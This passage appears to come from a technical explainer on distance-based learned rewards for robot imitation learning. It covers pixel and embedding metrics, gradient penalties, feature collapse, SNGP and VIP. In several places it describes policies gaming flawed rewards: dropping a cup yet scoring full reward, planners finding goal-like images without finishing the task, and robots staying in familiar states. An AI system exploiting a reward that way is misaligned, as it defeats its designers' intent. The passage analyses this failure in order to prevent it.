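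Later work, including *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) and *PAMD* (2026), studies how to approximate such distances with neural networks. Without such a network, the usual way to compare images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values.

### A moved block and a brighter room

Suppose the camera image is 84×84 pixels, with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the block covers 4×4 pixels. If the block moves far enough that it doesn't overlap its old position, 16 pixels turn black and 16 turn white. The Euclidean distance between the two images is √32, or about 5.66, whether the block moved 4 pixels or 60.

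Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes the image by √(7,056 × 0.01) = 8.4. (White pixels cannot exceed 1, but leaving them unchanged lowers this figure by only 0.01.) Random camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel typically puts two pictures of an unchanged scene 5.9 apart, which is farther than moving the block across the floor would put them.

The flaw is well known in image research. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) shows that the Euclidean distance between two images of a disk depends only on how much the disks overlap, so it stops growing once they no longer overlap. *Manitest* (2015) calls this kind of failure "a well-known fundamental issue". *METRA* (2023), a method for learning skills without rewards, avoids Euclidean distance between images because it is "not necessarily meaningful".

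Suppose that an image with no block also has a true reward of 0. Removing the block from its target changes 16 pixels, a distance of 4, and lowers the true reward by 10, so the slope bound L must be at least 2.5. The table gives the lower envelope for L = 2.5, based on one demonstration with the block at its target and a reward of 10.

| Image | Distance from the demonstration | True reward | Lower envelope |
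|---|---|---|---|
| Block removed | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Block moved 4 pixels | 5.66 | 9.3 | −4.1 |
| Block moved 60 pixels | 5.66 | 0 | −4.1 |
| Block at target, all pixels 0.1 brighter | 8.40 | 10 | −11 |

Every score in the last column is a valid lower bound, but the scores rank the outcomes badly. A policy that maximizes the lower envelope would lose the block rather than leave it at the target in slightly brighter light. A near miss also scores no higher than a block on the other side of the floor.

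The bound also permits scores that are far too high. At L = 2.5, the learned reward for the brighter image can be anything from −11 to 31, although nothing relevant has changed. If the robot can reach a light switch, the learned reward could favor turning on the light over moving the block.

Lowering L to 0.5 limits the light's effect on the reward to 4.2. But moving the block 60 pixels can then change the reward by at most 2.8, and removing it by at most 2, when each should lower the reward by 10. A slope bound on pixel distance either forces similar rewards for images that differ in ways that matter to the task or allows large differences in reward between images that are equivalent for the task.

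### The metric inside a gradient penalty

A designer who uses a gradient penalty has chosen Euclidean distance, perhaps without noticing. The penalty limits the Euclidean length of the gradient, and *Banach Wasserstein GAN* (Adler and Lunz, 2018) points out that this corresponds to measuring Euclidean distance between inputs. Spectral normalization also uses Euclidean distance, because singular values measure how much a matrix stretches Euclidean length.

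Suppose a reward sums the pixels of an 84×84 image and divides by 84. Each entry of its gradient is 1/84, so the gradient has length √(7,056 × (1/84)²) = 1 everywhere, which satisfies a gradient penalty with a target of 1. Yet brightening each pixel by 0.1 raises the reward by 8.4, the most that a Euclidean slope bound of 1 allows for that change.

Adler and Lunz show how to replace the Euclidean metric with any distance that comes from a *norm*, a rule for measuring the size of the difference between two images. They prove that a differentiable function has a slope of at most L under a norm exactly when the *dual norm* of its derivative never exceeds L. This dual norm is the function's fastest rate of change per unit of distance in any direction. If distance is the largest change in any pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the brightness reward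 this is 7,056 × 1/84 = 84, so a penalty with a target of 1 would now push the reward's slope down. In practice, only the formula for the gradient's size and the weight of the penalty need to change. The new formula takes little extra computation if the dual norm is easy to calculate, and Adler and Lunz suggest setting the weight near the average norm of the training images.

*Banach Wasserstein GAN* tested two families of norms on image generators. *Lᵖ norms* raise each pixel difference to the power p, sum the results and take the p-th root, so a higher p gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels. *Sobolev norms* can emphasize either broad structure or fine details such as edges. On a standard set of small photographs, p = 10 gave a quality score of 8.31, compared with 7.86 reported for the original gradient penalty. Some of the gain probably comes from better tuning, since the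 paper's own Euclidean version also did slightly better than the original.

In the block example, p = 10 would put the brighter image only 0.24 from the demonstration, compared with 1.32 for the image without a block and 1.41 for a moved block. But a move of 4 pixels would still count the same as a move of 60. A Sobolev norm that favors broad structure can give more weight to longer moves, but it also makes lighting matter more relative to the block, because a uniform change in brightness is the broadest possible structure. A designer who knows that lighting is irrelevant could build a norm that gives uniform brightness changes little weight, though real lighting rarely changes every pixel equally.

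The distance between block positions does not come from any norm on pixel differences. For such metrics, Adler and Lunz consider penalizing pairs of samples for which |r(x) − r(y)|/d(x, y) is too large. They expect this to be much noisier than a gradient penalty. When x and y are close together, the pairwise penalty constrains the slope only along the line between them, whereas a gradient penalty constrains it in every direction.

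Imitation learning also involves a hidden choice of metric. Yan, Schwing and Wang (*Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, 2023) tested an existing method that scores recorded states by how well they match an expert's. When they changed only its metric, from one based on the angle between state vectors to Euclidean distance, its results on simulated robots changed substantially. The method uses no gradient penalty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the metric.

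In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with a state that is close to an expert state in Euclidean distance but cannot reach it, while a more distant state can. They also trained a point to move through mazes, using a gradient-penalized critic as its reward. With raw coordinates, it scored 118 in a medium maze and 148 in a large one, but modest noise in the starting state reduced these scores to −17 and −11. With distances measured in a learned embedding, all scores stayed above 135. The embedding also changed the networks' input, so the metric may not explain the whole difference.

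### Meters, centimeters and radians

The same problem arises without images. A robot's state often includes positions, speeds and angles, and Euclidean distance adds their squared differences as if they had the same units.

Suppose the true reward falls by 10 for every meter between a gripper and its demonstrated position, and by 1 for every radian per second that a joint turns too fast. The smallest valid slope bound is about 10.05 if we record the position in meters and 1.005 if we record it in centimeters. The table compares the true loss for two unfamiliar states with a penalty equal to this bound times the distance.

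| Unfamiliar state | True loss | Penalty, in meters | Penalty, in centimeters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 centimeters away | 2 | 2.0 | 20.1 |
| Joint 0.5 radians per second too fast | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The misplaced gripper is closer to the demonstration than the fast joint if position is measured in meters, but 40 times farther away if it is measured in centimeters. Decimeters would give reasonable penalties of 2.8 for the gripper and 0.7 for the joint, because the reward then changes equally fast in both coordinates. However, choosing that unit requires knowing how fast the true reward changes in each coordinate.

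A common remedy is to rescale the coordinates. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales each one to run from 0 to 1 before measuring Euclidean distance, and notes that pixel values can be divided by 255. The scale matters for a gradient penalty with a fixed target even when every coordinate has the same unit. With a target of 1, turning one pixel from black to white can change the reward by up to 1 if intensities run from 0 to 1, but by up to 255 if they run from 0 to 255.

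Rescaling removes the arbitrary choice between meters and centimeters, but if the ranges come from the demonstrations, it assumes that deviations matter most in the coordinates the expert varied least. Suppose the expert kept the gripper's height within a 1-centimeter range. After rescaling, a 10-centimeter deviation would count ten times as much as crossing the full range of any other coordinate. This makes sense if the gripper was carrying a full glass, but not if the task never required lifting the gripper.

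Yan and colleagues note that scaling coordinates separately can correct a switch from inches to meters but not more complicated distortions. To test their own method, which uses a learned distance, they multiplied each state by a random matrix, making every recorded number a mixture of positions, angles and speeds. The method generally handled this distortion better than an earlier one that does not use distances between states.

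## Distance measured in a learned embedding

Instead of comparing images pixel by pixel, we can convert each image into a shorter list of numbers and measure distances between the lists. A learned map φ that does this is an *embedding*, and it usually consists of the early layers of a neural network. The reward is then

r(x) = g(φ(x)),

where g is a second function that turns the embedding into a score.

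### The slopes multiply

Suppose g has a slope of at most L_g, and φ stretches the distance between any two images by at most a factor L_φ. Writing ‖x − y‖ for Euclidean distance,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L_g·‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L_g·L_φ·‖x − y‖.

The reward therefore has a slope of at most L_g in embedding distance and at most L_g·L_φ in pixel distance.

If φ outputs the block's position in the block-pushing example, the true reward has a slope of 1/6 in embedding distance. The table compares the lower envelopes for the two distances, based on one demonstration with the block at its target and a reward of 10.

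| Image | Embedding distance | True reward | Lower envelope, pixels | Lower envelope, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block moved 4 pixels | 4 | 9.3 | −4.1 | 9.3 |
| Block moved 60 pixels | 60 | 0 | −4.1 | 0 |
| Block at target, all pixels 0.1 brighter | 0 | 10 | −11 | 10 |

With the embedding, the lower envelope is exact for all three images. The room's lighting no longer matters, and a near miss scores higher than a block on the other side of the floor.

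The bound in pixel distance is looser. Moving the block from one corner of the image to the opposite one changes φ by 113 but the pixels by only 5.66, so L_φ is 20 and the product bound is about 3.3. The reward's steepest slope in pixel distance is about 1.8, because the reward stops falling once the block is 60 pixels away.

The embedding doesn't determine whether the reward rises or falls. The upper envelope has the same slope bound in the same embedding, and it gives a reward of 20 to the block that is 60 pixels from its target.

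### When a failure lands on a success

This φ works well because it keeps the one feature that matters. A learned φ may give the same output for images that differ in important ways. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes *feature collapse*, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same points in the embedding as familiar ones.

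If φ(x) = φ(z), the distance between x and z is zero, so the slope bound becomes |r(x) − r(z)| ≤ 0 and the two rewards must be equal, however large L_g is. Sanjuan and colleagues describe this for distances learned from data. They weight each input coordinate and choose the weights that predict best. Some weights can be zero, and inputs that differ only in those coordinates must then get the same value.

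If the embedding maps a new input to the same point as a training input with a different true reward, the band between the envelopes has zero width there, so the method assigns no uncertainty to a reward that may be completely wrong. A distance penalty is also zero, and its guarantee fails because no finite slope L* allows two inputs at distance zero to have different true rewards.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup to a shelf. Its state has two features, the distance p to the shelf and h, which is 1 if the gripper holds the cup and 0 if not. At the shelf, the true reward is 10 with the cup and 0 without it.

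Every demonstration is a success, so h is always 1. An engineer trains a small network to predict the expert's next movement and uses its first layer as φ. The engineer first subtracts each feature's average, a common step that makes h 0 in every recording. The weight on h then has no effect on the predictions, and weight decay gradually shrinks it to zero.

In the original features, an empty gripper at the shelf is at distance 1 from the last demonstrated state, so a penalty of 10 per unit of distance would correctly lower its score from 10 to 0. In the embedding, the distance is 0, so the score stays at 10. A policy could drop the cup immediately, move the empty gripper to the shelf and earn the full reward.

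Partial collapse is almost as bad. If the weight on h shrinks only to 0.01, the penalty is 0.1, and removing the error would take a penalty of 1,000 per unit. Policy training also pushes the policy toward such states, because the penalty is small for any state close to a good demonstration in the embedding, even if it is close only because φ has dropped a feature.

### Why training drops features

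Van Amersfoort and colleagues study networks whose output layer is a Gaussian process. Once such a network fits its data, making the embeddings of the training inputs more similar to each other lowers the remaining part of the training loss, so training encourages collapse.

Researchers trained networks to recognize ten kinds of object in small photographs, then checked whether the networks were less certain about photographs of house numbers. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. An existing method scored 0.498 without a constraint against collapse and 0.959 with one. A second method scored 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained versions also used a different network design, so the constraint may not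 explain the whole improvement. The version that scored 0.498 still classified 93.6 percent of the familiar images correctly, so good performance on familiar data does not rule out collapse.

A classifier's features can also collapse because training pulls images of the same class together. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this effect, known as *neural collapse*, to feature collapse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested a training term that makes each class more compact. The term improved classification but lowered the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, and the detector had trained on some images from one of the unfamiliar sets.

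*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets whose images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. It proves that the most compressed embedding that still predicts the labels contains no information about features that mark the domain, assuming that these are independent of the features that distinguish the classes. This is the closest parallel to learning from successful demonstrations, where success, like the domain, can be common to every example.

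Yang and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets by measuring the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbors in the training data. The table shows average results for ten of the datasets. Each entry is the percentage of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better.

| Embedding | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
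|---|---|---|
| Trained further on the dataset | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| General-purpose, left unchanged | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Both, one after the other | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The general-purpose embedding, which came from a network trained on a wide variety of images, was excellent at detecting other domains but worse at detecting new classes within the same domain. For a robot, such an embedding might detect that a kitchen is unfamiliar but miss a dropped cup. Yang and colleagues also point out that poor detection doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the detector may be using it badly.

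### Doubling the embedding

Embedding distances have no natural unit. If we double every number that φ outputs and have g halve its inputs before it computes the score, the reward stays the same, but all distances double, so the slope of g halves.

A limit on the slope of g alone therefore does not restrict the reward if φ can change during training. In the block example, g has a slope of 1/6. Multiplying φ by 100 and rescaling g to match would reduce the slope to 1/600 without changing any reward. The same change would make a distance penalty with a fixed coefficient 100 times larger.

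Sanjuan and colleagues prevent this by requiring their weights to add up to 1, so they can't all be multiplied by the same factor, though an individual weight can still be zero. Another solution is to freeze φ before training g. A third is to limit the slope of φ as well, but an upper limit doesn't prevent collapse, because a φ that maps every image to the same point has a slope of zero.

### A lower limit on the slope

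Preventing collapse requires a lower limit on how much φ can shrink distances. The *bi-Lipschitz* condition sets limits on both sides:

L₁·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − y‖, with L₁ above 0.

An image at distance D from every demonstration is then at least L₁·D away in the embedding, so a distance penalty cannot vanish there.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, build this condition into a classifier called SNGP. It uses *residual blocks*, which add a correction f(x) to their input x. SNGP applies spectral normalization to keep the slope of f at or below some number α. If α is below 1, the correction can cancel only part of the distance between two inputs:

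‖x + f(x) − y − f(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − α)·‖x − y‖.

By the same argument, the block stretches distances by at most a factor of 1 + α. A chain of n blocks therefore scales distances by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network could shrink some distances by a factor of about 1,000 and stretch others by a factor of about 58. The published theorem also allows α = 1, where the lower limit is zero and no longer rules out collapse.

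SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows with distance in the embedding. Liu and colleagues trained it on the same ten kinds of object and tested how well it detected house numbers and photographs of 100 other classes. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | House numbers | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.781 | 0.835 |
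| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process output only | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ten standard networks combined | 0.964 | 0.888 |

Adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process improved the scores by only 0.014 and 0.018. Preserving distances therefore helped, but less than the full method's results might suggest. SNGP took about 6 milliseconds per image, versus 38 for the ten networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks it among the strongest single-network methods.

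SNGP approximates its Gaussian process, which causes a problem for a designer who wants to turn its uncertainty into a penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 training points, its uncertainty was high inside the gap, but with a million points it was almost as low there as on the data. The penalty for entering the gap would nearly disappear, although none of the new points were inside it. The method van Amersfoort and colleagues propose avoids this by using a different approximation.

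### The price of keeping every detail

The lower limit also applies to details that don't matter. In the block example, the brighter room is 8.4 from the demonstration in pixel distance, and a moved block is at most 5.66 away. If L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the brighter room must be at least 4.2 away in the embedding, while a moved block can be at most 11.3 away, however far it has moved. For the brighter room to be only a hundredth as far away as the moved block, L₂ would have to be at least about 150 times L₁. The closer the two limits are, the more the embedding reproduces the flaws of pixel distance.

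Liu and colleagues argue that the condition usually preserves meaningful distances, because the upper limit makes the network less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels and the lower limit keeps it sensitive to meaningful ones. But both limits depend on the same input distance, so if that is pixel distance, they are the same for meaningful and meaningless changes of equal size. A follow-up paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), raises the question of whether the method preserves meaningful distance or only pixel distance.

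The condition also can't hold for all possible images if the embedding is shorter than the input, because any continuous map from 7,056 pixel values to fewer numbers must send some different images to the same point. The condition may still hold on the much smaller set of images that a camera would record, but a learned policy may reach images outside that set.

Designers have to tune the limit. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), the need to balance accuracy against sensitivity to distance may discourage people from using SNGP.

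### Distances built from rewards

Another approach is to learn a distance that reflects the task. The bisimulation metric puts two states far apart if the same actions lead to different rewards, so it would separate a held cup from a dropped one and ignore lighting that has no effect on the task.

Demonstrations don't contain the rewards needed to compute a bisimulation metric. If we use the current learned reward instead, errors in the reward can distort the metric, and the distorted metric can then reinforce those errors. Suppose the learned reward is zero everywhere, which is consistent with any expert's behavior. The bisimulation distance between any two states is then also zero. Le Lan and colleagues show that only constant functions are continuous when all distances are zero, so the metric would permit only a constant reward. Training the two together could settle on this useless pair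 without any sign of an error.

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning avoids the circularity because its data include rewards. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021), the distance between two state-action pairs is

d = (difference in immediate reward) + γ·(average distance between the next states when both take the same random action).

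A network learns an embedding whose Euclidean distances match this formula on recorded transitions. While training the policy, the method looks up the distance d from the policy's action to nearby recorded ones and adds a bonus proportional to

Q·e^(−βd),

where Q is the estimated long-run value and β controls how fast the bonus shrinks with distance. Like the multiplication in PURPLE, this has the intended effect only if Q is positive. With β = 0.25, a value of −50 would give a bonus of −50 on the data and about −18 at distance 4, which favors the unfamiliar action. Dadashi and colleagues rescale all recorded rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps the true values from being negative.

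They tested the method on simulated robots, with 12 datasets for walking or running and 12 for tasks performed with a robotic hand. These are the average scores:

| Bonus | Walking and running | Hand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Learned distance | 48.0 | 45.0 |

Staying close to the data produced almost all of the improvement, and learning the distance added very little. The learned distance was ahead on the hand tasks only because of one dataset, in which the hand moves a ball. Without that dataset, Euclidean distance would be slightly ahead. The inputs were positions and speeds, and Dadashi and colleagues expect Euclidean distance to do much worse on images.

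They also warn that their learned distance can merge different states when rewards are rare. In a small maze with a single rewarded square, it tended to merge the squares far from the reward. Demonstrations without rewards are the extreme case. If we record every missing reward as zero, the first term of the formula is always zero, and the only bounded solution is a distance of zero between all state-action pairs.

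### Distance to a picture of the goal

We can also learn a distance from time instead of rewards. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, which trains an embedding φ on videos of people doing everyday activities so that the distance between two frames reflects how many steps separate them, with later steps discounted. A person then supplies a picture of the finished task, and the robot earns a reward whenever it gets closer to that picture in the embedding.

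The score −‖φ(x) − φ(goal)‖ is the lower envelope for a single demonstration with a reward of 0 and a slope bound of 1, so the formula itself makes the score fall as φ(x) moves away from φ(goal). The remaining risk is that φ puts the wrong images close to the goal.

Ma and colleagues compared VIP with other embeddings on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, using the same formula to compute the score in each. When they let a planner search through more action sequences for each decision, VIP's success rate rose to 44 percent, but the other embeddings often did worse, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. The score fell with distance from the goal in every embedding, but this was not enough protection, because a stronger search found images that were close to the goal in the embedding without being close to completing the task.

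The VIP paper also reports training a real robot on four tasks with about 20 demonstrations each. Training used VIP's reward to give more weight to the recorded steps that made the most progress. The robot succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of attempts, compared with 10 to 50 percent when it copied all steps equally using the same embedding.

When Ma and colleagues trained the VIP embedding on only the 20 or so demonstrations of each task, the robot failed every time, and safety checks stopped almost all attempts. This suggests that a few successful demonstrations are not enough to learn a useful embedding, though it doesn't show that feature collapse was the cause. The policy used the same embedding as its input, and it also failed when trained to copy the expert without any reward.

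### Tests in unfamiliar scenes

In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) tested whether learned distances shrink as a camera approaches its goal in buildings absent from the training data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the distances are in the right order and 0 if the order is random. Each column shows the longest starting distance from the goal, in steps.

| Model | 20 steps | 100 steps |
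|---|---|---|
| Original VIP | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VIP retrained for navigation | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| VLD | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The original VIP was designed for handling objects, so its low scores aren't surprising, but VIP was still far behind after retraining. VLD is trained on about 3,000 hours of video and takes the current view and the goal image together as input instead of embedding each separately. This probably makes it more accurate, but its output isn't guaranteed to satisfy the triangle inequality, so the envelope formulas might fail. The choice of training videos also mattered. A version of VLD trained only on real-world footage, much of it of people walking without a clear destination, predicted nearly the same distance for every pair of images in these buildings.

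Learned rewards have had mixed results at best in new scenes. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward based on embeddings did worse in a new scene than either hand-written rules or a reward from a learned model of the environment. In one test, the robot had to put garlic instead of a pepper on a plate, and the policy trained on the embedding reward failed to pick up the garlic. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that reward models trained on large collections of robot demonstrations often mis-score scenes that mean the same thing but look different. According to *Robometer* (2026), earlier large-scale reward models were tested mainly on robot arms, camera angles or scenes like those in their training data.

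O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, tested a distance penalty almost directly. They scored each camera image by its average embedding distance to the 10 nearest images in the robot's training data, and used the negative of this distance as the reward. Before training a policy, they checked how well the distance distinguished failed attempts from successful ones. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the AUROC was 0.82 with embeddings from the policy's image encoder, but 0.31 with embeddings from the output of its language model. In the second case, failed attempts were usually closer to the training data than successful ones, so a distance penalty would have favored the failures.

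Even with the better embedding, they kept a large penalty for failed attempts, because a robot rewarded on distance alone could score well by staying in familiar starting positions. The penalty requires someone to label each attempt as a success or a failure. Across the original tasks and versions with changed conditions, the resulting policy succeeded 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent for a policy trained only on success and failure. It did better when the camera had moved (66.7 against 61.9 percent) but worse when the lighting had changed (93.3 against 95.6 percent).

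The distance was least useful for a real two-armed robot that had to handle the lid of a pen. In the failed attempts, the robot grasped correctly and then the grip slipped, which is hard to see in an image. For individual images, the AUROC was 0.56, close to chance.
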